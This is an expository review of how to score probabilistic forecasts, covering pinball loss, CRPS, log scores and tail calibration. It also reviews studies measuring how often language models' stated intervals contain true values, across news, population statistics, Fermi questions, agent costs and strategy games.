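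Studies of language models usually have fewer quantiles. Lee and colleagues use the pinball losses at the five percentiles they request. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) join the p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90 with straight lines and calculate the CRPS of the result. A score from these five values depends on how far outcomes fall above the p90, but not on how the forecaster would distribute probability above it.

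Even the full CRPS gives little weight to the far tail. Suppose a forecaster has the payroll distribution exactly right up to its p90 of 360 but puts the remaining 10% of probability at 360. The expected CRPS is 85.8 for the true distribution and 87.0 for this one, so ruling out every cost above 360 worsens the score by only 1.4%.

Splitting the CRPS by quantile recovers some of the lost detail. Merrill and colleagues did this for long-range forecasts on which the Brier score at a single threshold and the CRPS had ranked models in opposite orders, and they traced a fault to the p90. The two scores can disagree this way because the Brier score at one threshold never exceeds 1. If a model raises its p90 from 400 to 40,000, the probability it gives to values above 200 may not change, but its CRPS can become very large.

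### Raw scale and log scale

An evaluator could also take the logarithm of each forecast and outcome before scoring, which measures errors as ratios instead of in units of cost. The best p95 is the same either way, because the cost exceeds 518 exactly when its logarithm exceeds the logarithm of 518, so both events have the same 5% probability. Bauer gives the general form of the loss, which applies any strictly increasing function to the forecast and outcome and is still lowest on average at the true quantile. Means don't have this property. In the payroll example, the average cost is 165, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a cost of 100.

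The choice of scale affects how much each error adds to the pinball loss. The table shows how much the average loss exceeds that of the true p95 when the forecast p95 is too low or too high by a factor of 2.87 (the mirrored forecast's p95 is too low by this factor).

| Stated p95 | Exceedance rate | Excess loss, raw scale | Excess loss, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 (too low) | 27.7% | 25 | 0.097 |
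| 518 (correct) | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,485 (too high) | 0.3% | 34 | 0.033 |

On the raw scale, overstating the p95 is the worse error. On the log scale, understating it is about three times as bad.

The exceedance rate explains the reversal. As shown above, moving a p95 by one unit changes the average loss by the gap between its exceedance rate and 5%. Between 181 and 518, this gap is as large as 23 percentage points. Above 518, it can't exceed 5 points, because the exceedance rate can't fall below zero. But on the raw scale, 1,485 is 967 units above 518 and 181 is only 337 below it, so the smaller gap adds more loss in total. On the log scale the two distances are equal, so the larger gap below 518 gives the p95 of 181 the higher loss.

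If a model's p95s are sometimes far too low and sometimes far too high, a raw score mostly penalizes the high ones. The same holds when the error affects the whole distribution. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the expected CRPS is always better for a forecast that is too small by some factor than for one that is too large by the same factor. For a factor of two, a change of variable shows that doubling every quantile raises the expected CRPS by exactly twice as much as halving them. For the payroll project, the excess CRPS is 24 for doubling and 12 for halving.

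*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows the same asymmetry in growth rates. If an epidemic grows for ten weeks to 1,000 cases, a forecaster who underestimates the weekly growth rate by 0.1 predicts 368 cases, which is 632 too few. One who overestimates it by 0.1 predicts 2,718, which is 1,718 too many. On the log scale, both errors are 1. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on the log scale, the ranking of models changed. Log-scale scores penalized missing the start of an upswing more, and missing the downturn after a peak less, than scores on the original scale.

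The choice of scale also determines which questions count most toward the total score. If the officer's list contains ten projects like the payroll system and one that is a hundred times as large, the large project contributes about ten times as much to the total raw CRPS as the other ten together. On the log scale, all eleven count equally if their uncertainty is the same in ratio terms. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses a log interval score for this reason.

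The officer pays in money, so the raw scale is a reasonable choice for judging which forecaster would have saved the council more. The log scale is better for judging how well a model estimates uncertainty across questions of very different sizes. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every case count before taking logarithms.

If a quantity has no finite mean, as the data on the largest IT cost overruns suggested, the expected raw pinball loss and the expected CRPS are infinite for every forecast, including the correct one. The average loss over a sample never converges, because sooner or later a new outcome outweighs all the previous ones. Two forecasters can still be compared by the difference between their pinball losses on the same question, which for two p95s can't exceed 0.95 times the gap between them. Scoring on the log scale also works, because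 the logarithm of a Pareto quantity always has a finite mean.

### The log score

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave the actual outcome. Suppose the payroll project costs 2,000. The forecast with half the true log spread gave this outcome a density about 350,000 times lower than the true distribution did, so its log score is worse by 12.8. The CRPS is similar for both, at 1,855 for the narrow forecast and 1,751 for the true distribution. Both put most of their probability far below 2,000, and the CRPS mainly reflects that distance.

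The log score also removes the need to choose a scale. Taking the logarithm of the quantity multiplies every forecast's density at the outcome by the same factor, so the difference between two forecasts' scores stays the same.

According to Wu and Griffin, the expected gap between a forecast's log score and the true distribution's equals the divergence of the PIT values from an even spread between 0 and 1. Reversing a PIT histogram from left to right doesn't change this divergence. The log score therefore detects an error in either tail but doesn't show which tail it is in. An evaluator has to look at the histogram to find out.

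The log score can't be computed from five percentiles alone because they don't specify a density. It needs either a full distribution or an assumption about how probability is spread between and beyond the percentiles. It also becomes infinite if a forecast gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs. The FluSight influenza forecasting challenge capped the penalty at 10 to prevent this, but Bracher and colleagues note that the capped score is no longer proper.

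They also describe a case in which the two kinds of score disagree. One forecast of the hospital beds needed has a mean of 60 and a p95 of 118. A second, sharper forecast has a mean of 80 and a p95 of 128. The outcome is 190. The first forecast gets the better log score because its wider spread makes 190 slightly less implausible. The second gets the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better), using the values in *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). A hospital that prepared for the p95 would have had ten more beds with the second forecast, but still 62 too few.

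Each score has a bias when no forecast is correct. Buchweitz and colleagues show that the log score usually penalizes a spread that is too narrow by some factor more than one that is too wide by the same factor, while the CRPS does the opposite. For a Pareto quantity, the log score also penalizes a tail that is too thin more than one that is too heavy. If the true shape is 1.3, the average penalty is 0.31 for a forecast of 2.6, which makes the tail too thin, and 0.19 for a forecast of 0.65. In data from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub and a retail sales competition, forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high on the log score as on the CRPS. If a model wins on both scores, neither bias is likely to explain its lead.

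### Selecting questions by their outcomes

Testing the upper tail only on projects that turned out to be very expensive makes even perfect forecasts look bad. Suppose every project has the same true cost distribution and the model gives it correctly each time. The most expensive tenth of projects are those that cost more than the p90. Half of these fall between the p90 and the p95, inside the 90% interval, and the other half fall above it. Coverage is 90% over all projects, but 50% in the most expensive tenth and zero in the most expensive twentieth.

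In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed that scoring forecasts only on the largest outcomes rewards exaggeration. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a distribution with its own mean. The "perfect" forecaster knew each distribution's mean and spread. The "extremist" knew them too but added 2.5 to every forecast, which was 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's CRPS was 0.46 and the extremist's was 2.05, where lower is better. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96.

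The same thing happens when an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome. If the weight is 1 above some level and 0 below it, the forecaster's best strategy is to report the distribution of outcomes above that level, as though the outcome were certain to exceed it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that a forecaster who expects to be evaluated only after a catastrophe loses nothing by predicting one every time.

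The distortion is smaller when forecasters can tell large cases from small ones in advance. Suppose projects have different known medians, whose standard deviation on the log scale is three times that of the remaining uncertainty. A calibrated model's 90% intervals then cover about 86% of the top tenth of outcomes, instead of 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko report coverage grouped by the size of the true answer. Their questions have answers ranging from fractions to more than 100,000, so selection probably explains only part of any decline for large answers. Grouping questions by the model's own median would remove the distortion, because the evaluator could do it before knowing any outcomes.

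Selecting by true probability has a similar effect. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to each of many events, half of which have a true probability of 2% and half 18%. The model is calibrated, but if we keep only the events with a true probability below 5%, it seems to overestimate them fivefold. Lee and colleagues, who selected their rare events this way, point out that grouping questions by true probability does not itself measure calibration. Some of the overestimation they found must therefore come from the selection.

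### Weighted scores and tail-calibration plots

The threshold-weighted CRPS is a proper score that emphasizes the upper tail by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. It adds up the Brier scores at all thresholds above, say, 360, and includes every project, whether or not its cost exceeded 360. A forecaster who exaggerates is therefore penalized on all the projects that stay cheap. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restored the correct order for the upper tail, with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. A third forecaster, who gave the overall distribution for every case, scored 0.019.

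Weighting removes variation from the rest of the distribution but doesn't magnify errors in the tail. With a weight of 1 above 360 and 0 below, the forecaster who thinks that the payroll cost can't exceed 360 has an expected score of 28.1, compared with 26.9 for the true distribution. The difference is still 1.2, as for the full CRPS, but it is now 4.4% of the score. Lerch and colleagues also found that tests with weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the correct distribution than tests with the ordinary log score. The theoretical reason is that when one of two forecasts is the truth, the most powerful test compares their full likelihoods, as the log score does.

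A plot can show what kind of error a tail contains. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) check how often outcomes exceed a high threshold and by how much.

A test of how often outcomes exceed a threshold divides the number that do by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. If a model's probabilities for 200 projects add up to 10 and 20 projects exceed the threshold, the ratio is 2, so the model gives these events half the probability it should. When the threshold for each question is the model's own p95, the ratio is the share of outcomes above it divided by 5%.

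One way to check whether a model correctly predicts how far outcomes exceed a threshold is to calculate where each exceedance falls within the part of the forecast above that threshold. Suppose the threshold for a project's cost is 500, the model puts 5% of its probability above 500 and 1% above 1,000, and the project costs 1,000. Then 4 of the 5 percentage points lie between the threshold and the outcome, which gives a value of 0.8. Over many exceedances, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the forecast tail is too thin.

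Each check can miss an error that the other catches. A forecaster who halves every probability above the threshold keeps the shape of the tail and so passes the size check, but predicts only half as many exceedances as occur. A forecaster can also predict the right number of exceedances overall but assign the risk to the wrong projects. The size check catches this error because the large outcomes come from projects with thin forecast tails. Allen and colleagues combine both checks in one curve, which should follow the diagonal of the plot.

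A flat PIT histogram doesn't guarantee that a forecast is calibrated in the tail. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster who is too high half the time and too low the other half. The errors cancel over the whole range but not above a high threshold.

In theory, tail calibration is defined for thresholds that rise without limit. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed threshold, which is necessary with a finite sample. A higher threshold gives more information about extremes but leaves fewer outcomes to check. Checking how far outcomes exceed the threshold also requires a forecast distribution above it, so this check can't go beyond the p90 if that is the highest percentile a model gave.

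### What average scores cannot establish

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that a good average score can't establish that a forecast has the right tail, even with many questions. Their argument applies to every proper score. If a forecast mixes the true distribution with a tiny share of a heavier-tailed one, the heavier tail dominates the mixture far enough out, however small its share. But as the share shrinks, the forecast's expected score approaches that of the true distribution.

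A forecast for the payroll project could mix 99.9% of the true lognormal with 0.1% of a Pareto distribution that starts at 100 and has a shape of 1.3. This would raise the expected CRPS by only about 0.00002, from 85.8, but it would give a cost above 100,000 about 50,000 times its true probability. The average CRPS could not reveal this error over any realistic number of projects. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that forecasts with nearly equal expected scores can have different tails.

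This result concerns the limiting shape of the tail, such as whether it has a finite mean. We can still test a p95 or a p99, because the expected pinball loss is lowest at the true quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that high quantiles, which are often what people need in practice, are easier to evaluate. With enough finished projects, the officer can find out whether a model's p95s are too low, but still has to assume how costs behave beyond the largest one on record.

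| Check | Ben's error: 90% coverage, all misses above | Identifies the faulty tail | Error beyond the last stated quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided coverage | Missed | No | Missed |
| Exceedance rate at each quantile | Detected | Yes | Missed |
| Pinball loss at each quantile | Detected | Yes, but raw losses emphasize the upper tail | Missed |
| Interval score | Detected | Only after splitting it by bound | Missed |
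| Brier score at one threshold | Detected only if the probability there is wrong | Only for a threshold in that tail | Missed, unless the threshold lies there |
| CRPS from p10 to p90 | Detected only if those quantiles are wrong too | Only after splitting it by quantile | Missed |
| CRPS of a full distribution | Detected | Only after splitting it by quantile | Detected weakly |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | Detected | Yes, for the tail it weights | Detected weakly |
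| Log score | Detected | No | Detected if outcomes fall there |
| Tail-calibration plot | Detected | Yes | Detected if enough outcomes fall there |

The last four rows require a full distribution. Every entry other than "missed" for errors beyond the last stated quantile also requires one, except the Brier score's.

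## How often do the models' intervals contain the true value?

Language models' intervals miss the true value much more often than they should. In the studies below, intervals meant to contain the true value 90 to 99% of the time did so about 6 to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Nearly all of these studies report only two-sided coverage, so they show how often the true value fell outside the interval but not whether it was above or below it.

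### Forecasts of numbers in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. One question was how large the silver market's supply deficit would be in 2025 (the answer was 117.6 million ounces). The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the documented end of every model's training data. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025. It then gave a median and the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval.

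No model's 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 62.7% and 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves these figures by only one or two points. The best model's intervals missed the true value about twice as often as the expected 10%, and the worst model's nearly four times as often.

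Even these figures may overstate how well the models forecast, because some of the questions hardly required a forecast. Two of the three sample questions in the paper concern events from before September 2025. One asks how much climate finance developed countries have promised per year by 2035, a figure governments agreed on in November 2024. The other asks for the death toll of an Air India crash in June 2025. A model that finds such a number can give a very narrow interval and still be right. If a fifth of the questions were like this and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right, its coverage on the rest would be 74%.

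Across all models, the intervals contained the true value (coverage) on about 86% of questions where the model stopped after one round of searching, and 65% where it took five rounds. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that harder questions needed more searches, which seems a more likely explanation than searching itself reducing coverage.

They also found that models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further off, and took this as a sign that the models have some sense of their own uncertainty. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value, so both measures are large when the true value is unexpectedly small. This would produce some of the pattern even if the models had no such sense.

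### Population statistics and rough estimates

Coverage was much lower for population statistics. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life. They took 100 questions from each of four datasets, on personality traits, a US health survey, health statistics by country, and jobs and salaries. They calculated the answers from the raw data so the models were unlikely to have seen them in print.

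The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9 and 44% of the time. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2, and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku also gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions. Most unusable answers in the study were refusals or requests for clarification. If the models declined the harder questions, their intervals would have contained the true value even less often on the full set.

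The prompt wording may partly explain the misses. One sample prompt asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In survey statistics, this term usually refers to sampling error, the uncertainty from surveying only part of a population. If 40% of 5,000 respondents say yes, the interval runs from about 38.6% to 41.4%. A model that put an interval this narrow around a rough guess would nearly always miss. The same prompt asks how many Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without saying where "extremely high" begins. Hobor and colleagues didn't compare wordings, so we don't know how much this mattered.

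Some of the intervals were also in the wrong place. On percentage questions from the US health survey, the median of the models' estimates was 18.0%, while the median of the true values was 40.3%. With estimates this far off, intervals of a reasonable width would still have missed many of the answers. Most of the quantities in this study are percentages and averages without heavy tails.

*OpenEstimate* includes a more skewed quantity, the money that companies raise from investors. Renda and colleagues asked models for 178 population statistics, 61 of them from a database of company finances, such as the average funding of non-technology companies outside the US with more than 10 employees. The models gave full distributions. The paper reports how often the true value fell in each quarter of the distribution and how many standard deviations it was from the mean, but it doesn't report the coverage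 of any interval.

In all three subject areas, too many true values fell in the lowest quarter of the models' predicted distributions, so the models tended to overestimate. For company finances, too many fell in the highest quarter as well. Even the best models needed about three standard deviations on either side of their mean to capture 80% of these values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution. For jobs and salaries, the distributions were, if anything, too wide.

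These averages are hard to estimate even with some data. Renda and colleagues compared o4-mini's estimates with estimates from small random samples of the same population. For jobs and salaries, o4-mini was closer to the truth than a sample of five 37% of the time, and closer than a sample of 30 only 9% of the time. For company finances, it was closer 51% of the time for both sample sizes, probably because a few enormous companies can dominate the average of 30, so the larger sample helps much less.

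Fermi questions ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people would know, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13). In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FermiEval from Fermi questions in a school science competition and used 500 of them for testing. Each answer is a power of ten, and the models had to give both bounds of their intervals as powers of ten with whole-number exponents.

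On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the right power of ten about 65% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small and are now old. Their bounds were exponents, and so already on a log scale, which makes it unlikely that the misses came from the mirrored intervals described earlier, where the forecaster adds and subtracts the same amount.

Bahaj and colleagues found that coverage depended heavily on the subject. GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals contained 67% of the answers to general-knowledge questions, 60% of the medical answers and 21% of the financial ones. GPT-3.5-turbo's intervals contained only 6% of the financial answers. The financial questions come from a dataset about company reports, but the prompt they describe contains only instructions and the question. Without the report, a model would have needed extremely wide intervals to be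 calibrated.

### Do the intervals widen when the target rises?

A 95% interval should be wider than an 80% interval for the same quantity. If the quantity is lognormal, it should be 1.53 times as wide on the log scale.

In FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed with the target. It was 63% at a target of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so there is no sign that coverage rose with the target. The bounds are whole-number powers of ten, which could hide smaller changes in the width the model intended. But a forecaster who rounded outwards to reach the target would have too much coverage, not too little.

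Bahaj and colleagues found the same pattern in the same model. On general-knowledge questions, its 60% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time, and its 95% intervals did so 67% of the time. The 60% intervals were therefore somewhat too wide and the 95% intervals far too narrow. A test of only the 60% intervals would have made the model look underconfident.

These coverage figures are stronger evidence than the lack of correlation between target and width in the same study. The true answers ranged up to nearly 10 trillion, so a few enormous intervals would dominate a correlation in raw units and could bring it close to zero even if every interval widened by the right factor.

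More recent models widen their intervals when asked for higher coverage, but not enough. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, giving them background text but no search tool. Coverage was below the target at all three levels, and the gap grew as the target rose.

The growing gap between target and actual coverage means that the models' 95% intervals are too narrow by a larger factor than their 80% intervals. Suppose instead that every interval had 70% of the correct width and the errors were normal on the log scale. Coverage would then be 63, 75 and 83% at the 80, 90 and 95% targets, so the gap would shrink from 17 points to 12.

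Stating a target still raises coverage. When Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90% from the prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. If the finance officer asked only for "a range" and got similar results, the payroll project's cost would have about a one-in-three chance of falling outside it.

### The perception-tunnel theory

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a reasonable distribution for the unknown quantity but uses only part of it each time it answers. They call this the perception tunnel. The part it uses is a continuous slice that contains a share β of the probability, and the slice's starting percentile is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − β. The model reports the slice's quantiles as if they were those of the whole distribution.

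Suppose β is 0.65 and the officer asks for a 90% interval for the payroll project. If the slice starts at the 10th percentile of the full distribution, it ends at the 75th. The slice's p5 is then at percentile 10 + 0.05 × 65 = 13.25 of the full distribution, and its p95 is at percentile 10 + 0.95 × 65 = 71.75. In our lognormal example, these percentiles correspond to costs of about 33 and 178, instead of the correct 19 and 518. The interval contains 71.75 − 13.25 = 58.5% of the full distribution.

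For an interval that should miss a share α of outcomes, a slice that starts at s gives these bounds, as percentiles of the full distribution:

- lower bound: s + β × α/2
- upper bound: s + β × (1 − α/2)

Subtracting one from the other cancels s and leaves β(1 − α), which is also the coverage if the full distribution is calibrated. Coverage therefore approaches β as the target approaches 100%.

The theory also predicts that, on average, misses are equally common above and below the interval. The share of outcomes below the interval is s + βα/2, and the share above it is 1 − s − β(1 − α/2). The average value of s is (1 − β)/2, which makes both shares average [1 − β(1 − α)]/2. With β = 0.65 and a 90% target, this is about 21% on each side. The derivation uses only percentiles, so it holds however skewed the quantity is, although in a heavy-tailed case the misses above would be much larger in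 money.

The table compares the predicted coverage with GPT-4o-mini's results in two studies. For each study, β is the least-squares fit to the results.

| Target | Fermi questions: observed | Predicted (β = 0.654) | General knowledge: observed | Predicted (β = 0.838) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | – | – | 69% | 50% |
| 70% | – | – | 68% | 59% |
| 80% | – | – | 68% | 67% |
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 68% | 75% |
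| 95% | 59% | 62% | 67% | 80% |
| 99% | 64% | 65% | – | – |

The theory roughly fits the Fermi results, but a flat line at 62% fits slightly better. Targets between 90 and 99% are too close together to distinguish the tunnel theory from the simpler explanation that the model's intervals don't depend on the requested percentage. The theory fails on the general-knowledge results, which cover a wider range of targets. It predicts that coverage rises by about 30 points between the 60% and 95% targets, but coverage didn't rise at all. It also can't explain coverage of 69% at a 60% target. Since β is at most 1, coverage should never exceed the target if the full distribution is calibrated. The two studies used different prompts, so the general-knowledge results don't directly refute the theory, but they favor the simpler explanation for this model.

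One part of the theory has better support. Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, which covered 85, 89 and 90% of the answers at the three targets. The token probabilities therefore reflected more uncertainty than the model's stated intervals did.

FermiEval doesn't report misses above and below the interval separately, so its results can't test the second prediction, that the two are equally common. The results of Renda and colleagues are hard to reconcile with that prediction, because the models they tested overestimated more often than they underestimated. One could also assume that the full distribution is itself in the wrong place, but then the equal split no longer follows.

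Repeating the same question many times would be a better test. With β = 0.65, the lower bound of a 90% interval should vary randomly between about the 3rd and 38th percentiles of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that the 5th percentile of these lower bounds equals the 5th percentile of the full distribution for any β. If a model gives nearly the same interval every time and still misses 40% of the answers, it can't be using a different slice of the distribution each time.

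### Coverage and the size of the answer

In QuantSightBench, most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the true answers between 1 and 10. For answers above 100,000, most models' intervals contained less than 65%, and several models' intervals contained less than 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that a poor sense of scale is a major obstacle to good forecasts.

The questions were sorted by their true answers, however, so some of the fall comes from the selection effect described in the previous section. This effect is larger when the questions are more uncertain. Suppose the medians for different questions centre on 100 and typically lie within a factor of 100 of it (one standard deviation on the log scale). If each outcome typically lies within a factor of 2 of its own median, a calibrated model's 90% intervals still cover 89% of the answers above 100,000. If the typical factor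 is 10, they cover about 82%. Sorting therefore probably explains only a small part of the fall, unless the questions were extremely uncertain.

Wrong units could account for more. If a question asks for dollars and the model answers in millions of dollars, the forecast is too low by a factor of a million, which adds about 20 × ln(1,000,000) = 276 to the question's log interval score. Gemini 3 Pro's average score for answers above 100,000 was 23.7, and such errors in 5% of the answers would contribute 14 of that. Several models also had high scores for answers between 0 and 1, where a model could easily write 5 instead of 0.05. The paper doesn't report how many answers had the wrong units.

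Small answers may also be easier to cover because many of them are whole numbers. An interval from 3 to 5 includes both ends, so it contains three possible values, and its coverage can be well above the target.

Sorting the questions by the model's predicted median would avoid the selection effect and help to separate these explanations. The prompt already asks for a median, so the data should exist. If coverage still fell as the predicted median rose, the model would have a real problem with large quantities. If an overconfident model's coverage were equally low in every group, the fall reported for large answers would be mostly an effect of the original sorting.

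Whether the missed values fall below or above their intervals would then suggest the cause. If they fall below, that would mean the largest predictions are often too high, perhaps because the model wrote a figure in dollars when the question asked for millions. If they fall above, that would mean the upper bounds are too low, the error that matters most for the finance officer's reserve.

### Costs and durations

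Few studies have asked models for intervals on costs or durations, and none of those discussed here measures coverage against a stated target. The closest is *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents. These are language models that carry out a task over many steps, such as running searches or editing files. An agent's running cost depends largely on how many tokens it reads and writes.

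Each agent was first recorded working on a task. The same model was then shown the record up to a given step and asked how much more it would need to finish. It could give a lower and an upper bound or answer "impossible". In three of the tasks, the budget was measured in tokens. The fourth task simulated an electronics distributor, using 22 weeks of real sales, and the model estimated the remaining cost in dollars, the time in weeks and the use of warehouse space.

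The table shows how often the interval contained the true remaining amount in runs that succeeded. Lin and colleagues tested five models on each task.

| Task | Quantity | Lowest hit rate | Highest hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software issues | Tokens | 6.5% (Qwen3 235B) | 44.3% (GPT-5.2 Instant) |
| Answering questions by searching | Tokens | 0% (Qwen3 235B) | 36.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
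| Box-pushing puzzle | Tokens | 8.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 46.4% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Running a distributor | Cost, time and space | 17.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 235B) | 50.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These hit rates are low, but we can't say how far they fall short, because the prompts didn't include a confidence level. In the token tasks, the models had to give an interval "as tight as possible" that still covered the true amount, which encourages narrow answers. The results also rest on fewer independent cases than the number of estimates suggests. Most combinations of model and task have 2,000 to 3,000 estimates, but these come from at most 128 runs, and estimates from the same run tend to be wrong together.

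In all 20 combinations of model and task, more estimates were too low than too high. For the distributor's costs, the middle of the model's interval was often no more accurate than simply projecting forward the average spending per step so far.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for single numbers instead of intervals. Eight models predicted their own token use on 500 software issues before starting work. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Actual use had a heavy right tail, and the issue with the highest use took about 7 million more tokens than the one with the lowest.

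Bai and colleagues also ran each model four times on every issue, which gives an idea of how wide a good interval would need to be. On average, the highest of the four token counts was about twice the lowest, and in some cases it was up to 30 times the lowest. If token counts across repeated runs follow a lognormal distribution, a ratio of two implies a 90% interval whose upper bound is about three times its lower bound. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the issue and the model would need an interval this wide, because token use varies between runs of the same model on the same issue.

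There is even less evidence about time estimates. In one test, *BRIDGE* (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an expert would need for a task, but the prompt requested one number instead of an interval. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) compared models' estimates of their own working time with the actual time on 68 tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-4o showed a weak positive relationship, and two small open models showed none. The paper points out that a model can't observe its own speed or how long it has been working.

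Work on software effort doesn't fill the gap either. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) covers 16 real projects, but the models predict story points, a relative measure of effort that doesn't convert directly into hours or money. *TokenCast* (2026) produces intervals for an agent's token costs, but they come from separate statistical models fitted to past runs, and the language model isn't asked for an estimate.

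### Why coverage differs so much between studies

Coverage figures for different targets are hard to compare, since 65% is a much worse result for a 99% interval than for a 90% one. The last column of the table therefore shows how many times wider the intervals would have to be to reach their target if the errors followed a normal curve around the middle of the interval. Real errors probably include more extreme misses than a normal curve does, so the true factors are likely larger.

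| Study and model | Questions | Target | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro | News forecasts | 90% | 79% | 1.3 times |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, DeepSeek v3.2 | News forecasts | 90% | 62% | 1.9 times |
| Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | General knowledge | 95% | 67% | 2.0 times |
| Epstein and colleagues, average | Fermi questions | 99% | 65% | 2.8 times |
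| Hobor and colleagues, highest result | Population statistics | 95% | 44% | 3.4 times |
| Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Finance | 95% | 21% | 7.3 times |
| Hobor and colleagues, lowest result | Population statistics | 95% | 9% | 17 times |

The choice of model explains only part of the range, because coverage also differed between two of the studies that tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. With background text but no search tool, its 90% intervals contained the true value in 65 to 73% of the news forecasts, depending on how much reasoning it did. Its 95% intervals contained the true value for 42.6% of the population statistics. To reach their stated coverage, the news intervals would need to be 1.5 to 1.8 times as wide, and the population intervals about 3.5 times as wide.

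The models probably vary the width of their intervals too little with how much they know. If every interval had about the same relative width, coverage would depend mainly on how accurate the estimates were. The results for population statistics fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates had a median error of about 23% and its coverage was 42.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median error of about 90% and coverage of 9.5%. Haiku would have needed much wider intervals than Opus to be calibrated.

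The models widen their intervals somewhat when they know less, but far too little. Bahaj and colleagues found that intervals were widest, relative to the size of their bounds, for the financial questions, where the models knew least, yet coverage was also lowest there. The news forecasts may have had the best coverage because the models could look up much of what they needed. No article gives a payroll project's final cost, so coverage on questions like that is probably lower than the 79% for the news forecasts.

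## Are the misses concentrated above the interval?

Researchers have published separate counts of how often true values exceeded the models' upper quantiles in two sets of forecasts, one about strategy games and one about historical measles outbreaks. In both, this happened far more often than it should have. Most of these quantities grow after the forecast date, though, so the results may not apply to something like a payroll project's cost.

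### Eight games, each continued 1,000 times

Lee and colleagues let FreeCiv's built-in computer players run eight games to turn 60, with five civilizations in each. They saved every game and ran 1,000 continuations of each save to turn 210, using different random seeds. The share of continuations above a stated p75 shows fairly precisely how good that one answer was.

For each game, the 24 models read a report of about 4,900 tokens with the state of every civilization at turn 60, the same figures for every fifth turn before that, and a log of events. Each model then gave five percentiles for each of 300 quantities, 60 at each of five dates between turn 90 and turn 210. The questions came in nine families. Some were about one civilization, such as how many technologies it would know or how many cities it would capture. Others were about totals over the whole game, such as the number of wonders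 (special buildings like the Great Wall).

Averaged over the models, 55.8% of outcomes 150 turns ahead were above the stated p75. With calibrated forecasts, at most 25% would be, and possibly fewer, because the quantities are whole numbers and an outcome equal to the p75 doesn't count as above it. The error was at least as large at the earlier dates.

| Turns ahead | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
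| Outcomes above p75 | 58.9% | 69.1% | 62.4% | 61.1% | 55.8% |

These rates show that misses above the models' 50% intervals outnumber misses below them at every date. If 55.8% of outcomes are above the p75, at most 44.2% can be below the p25. At 60 turns ahead, the limit is 30.9%.

With only eight games, one unusual game could change the rate a lot. When Lee and colleagues resampled the games, the rate at 150 turns stayed between 49.5% and 60.8% in 95% of the draws, so the result doesn't depend on one or two games. However, all eight used the same rules, and the rate might differ in a game with different rules.

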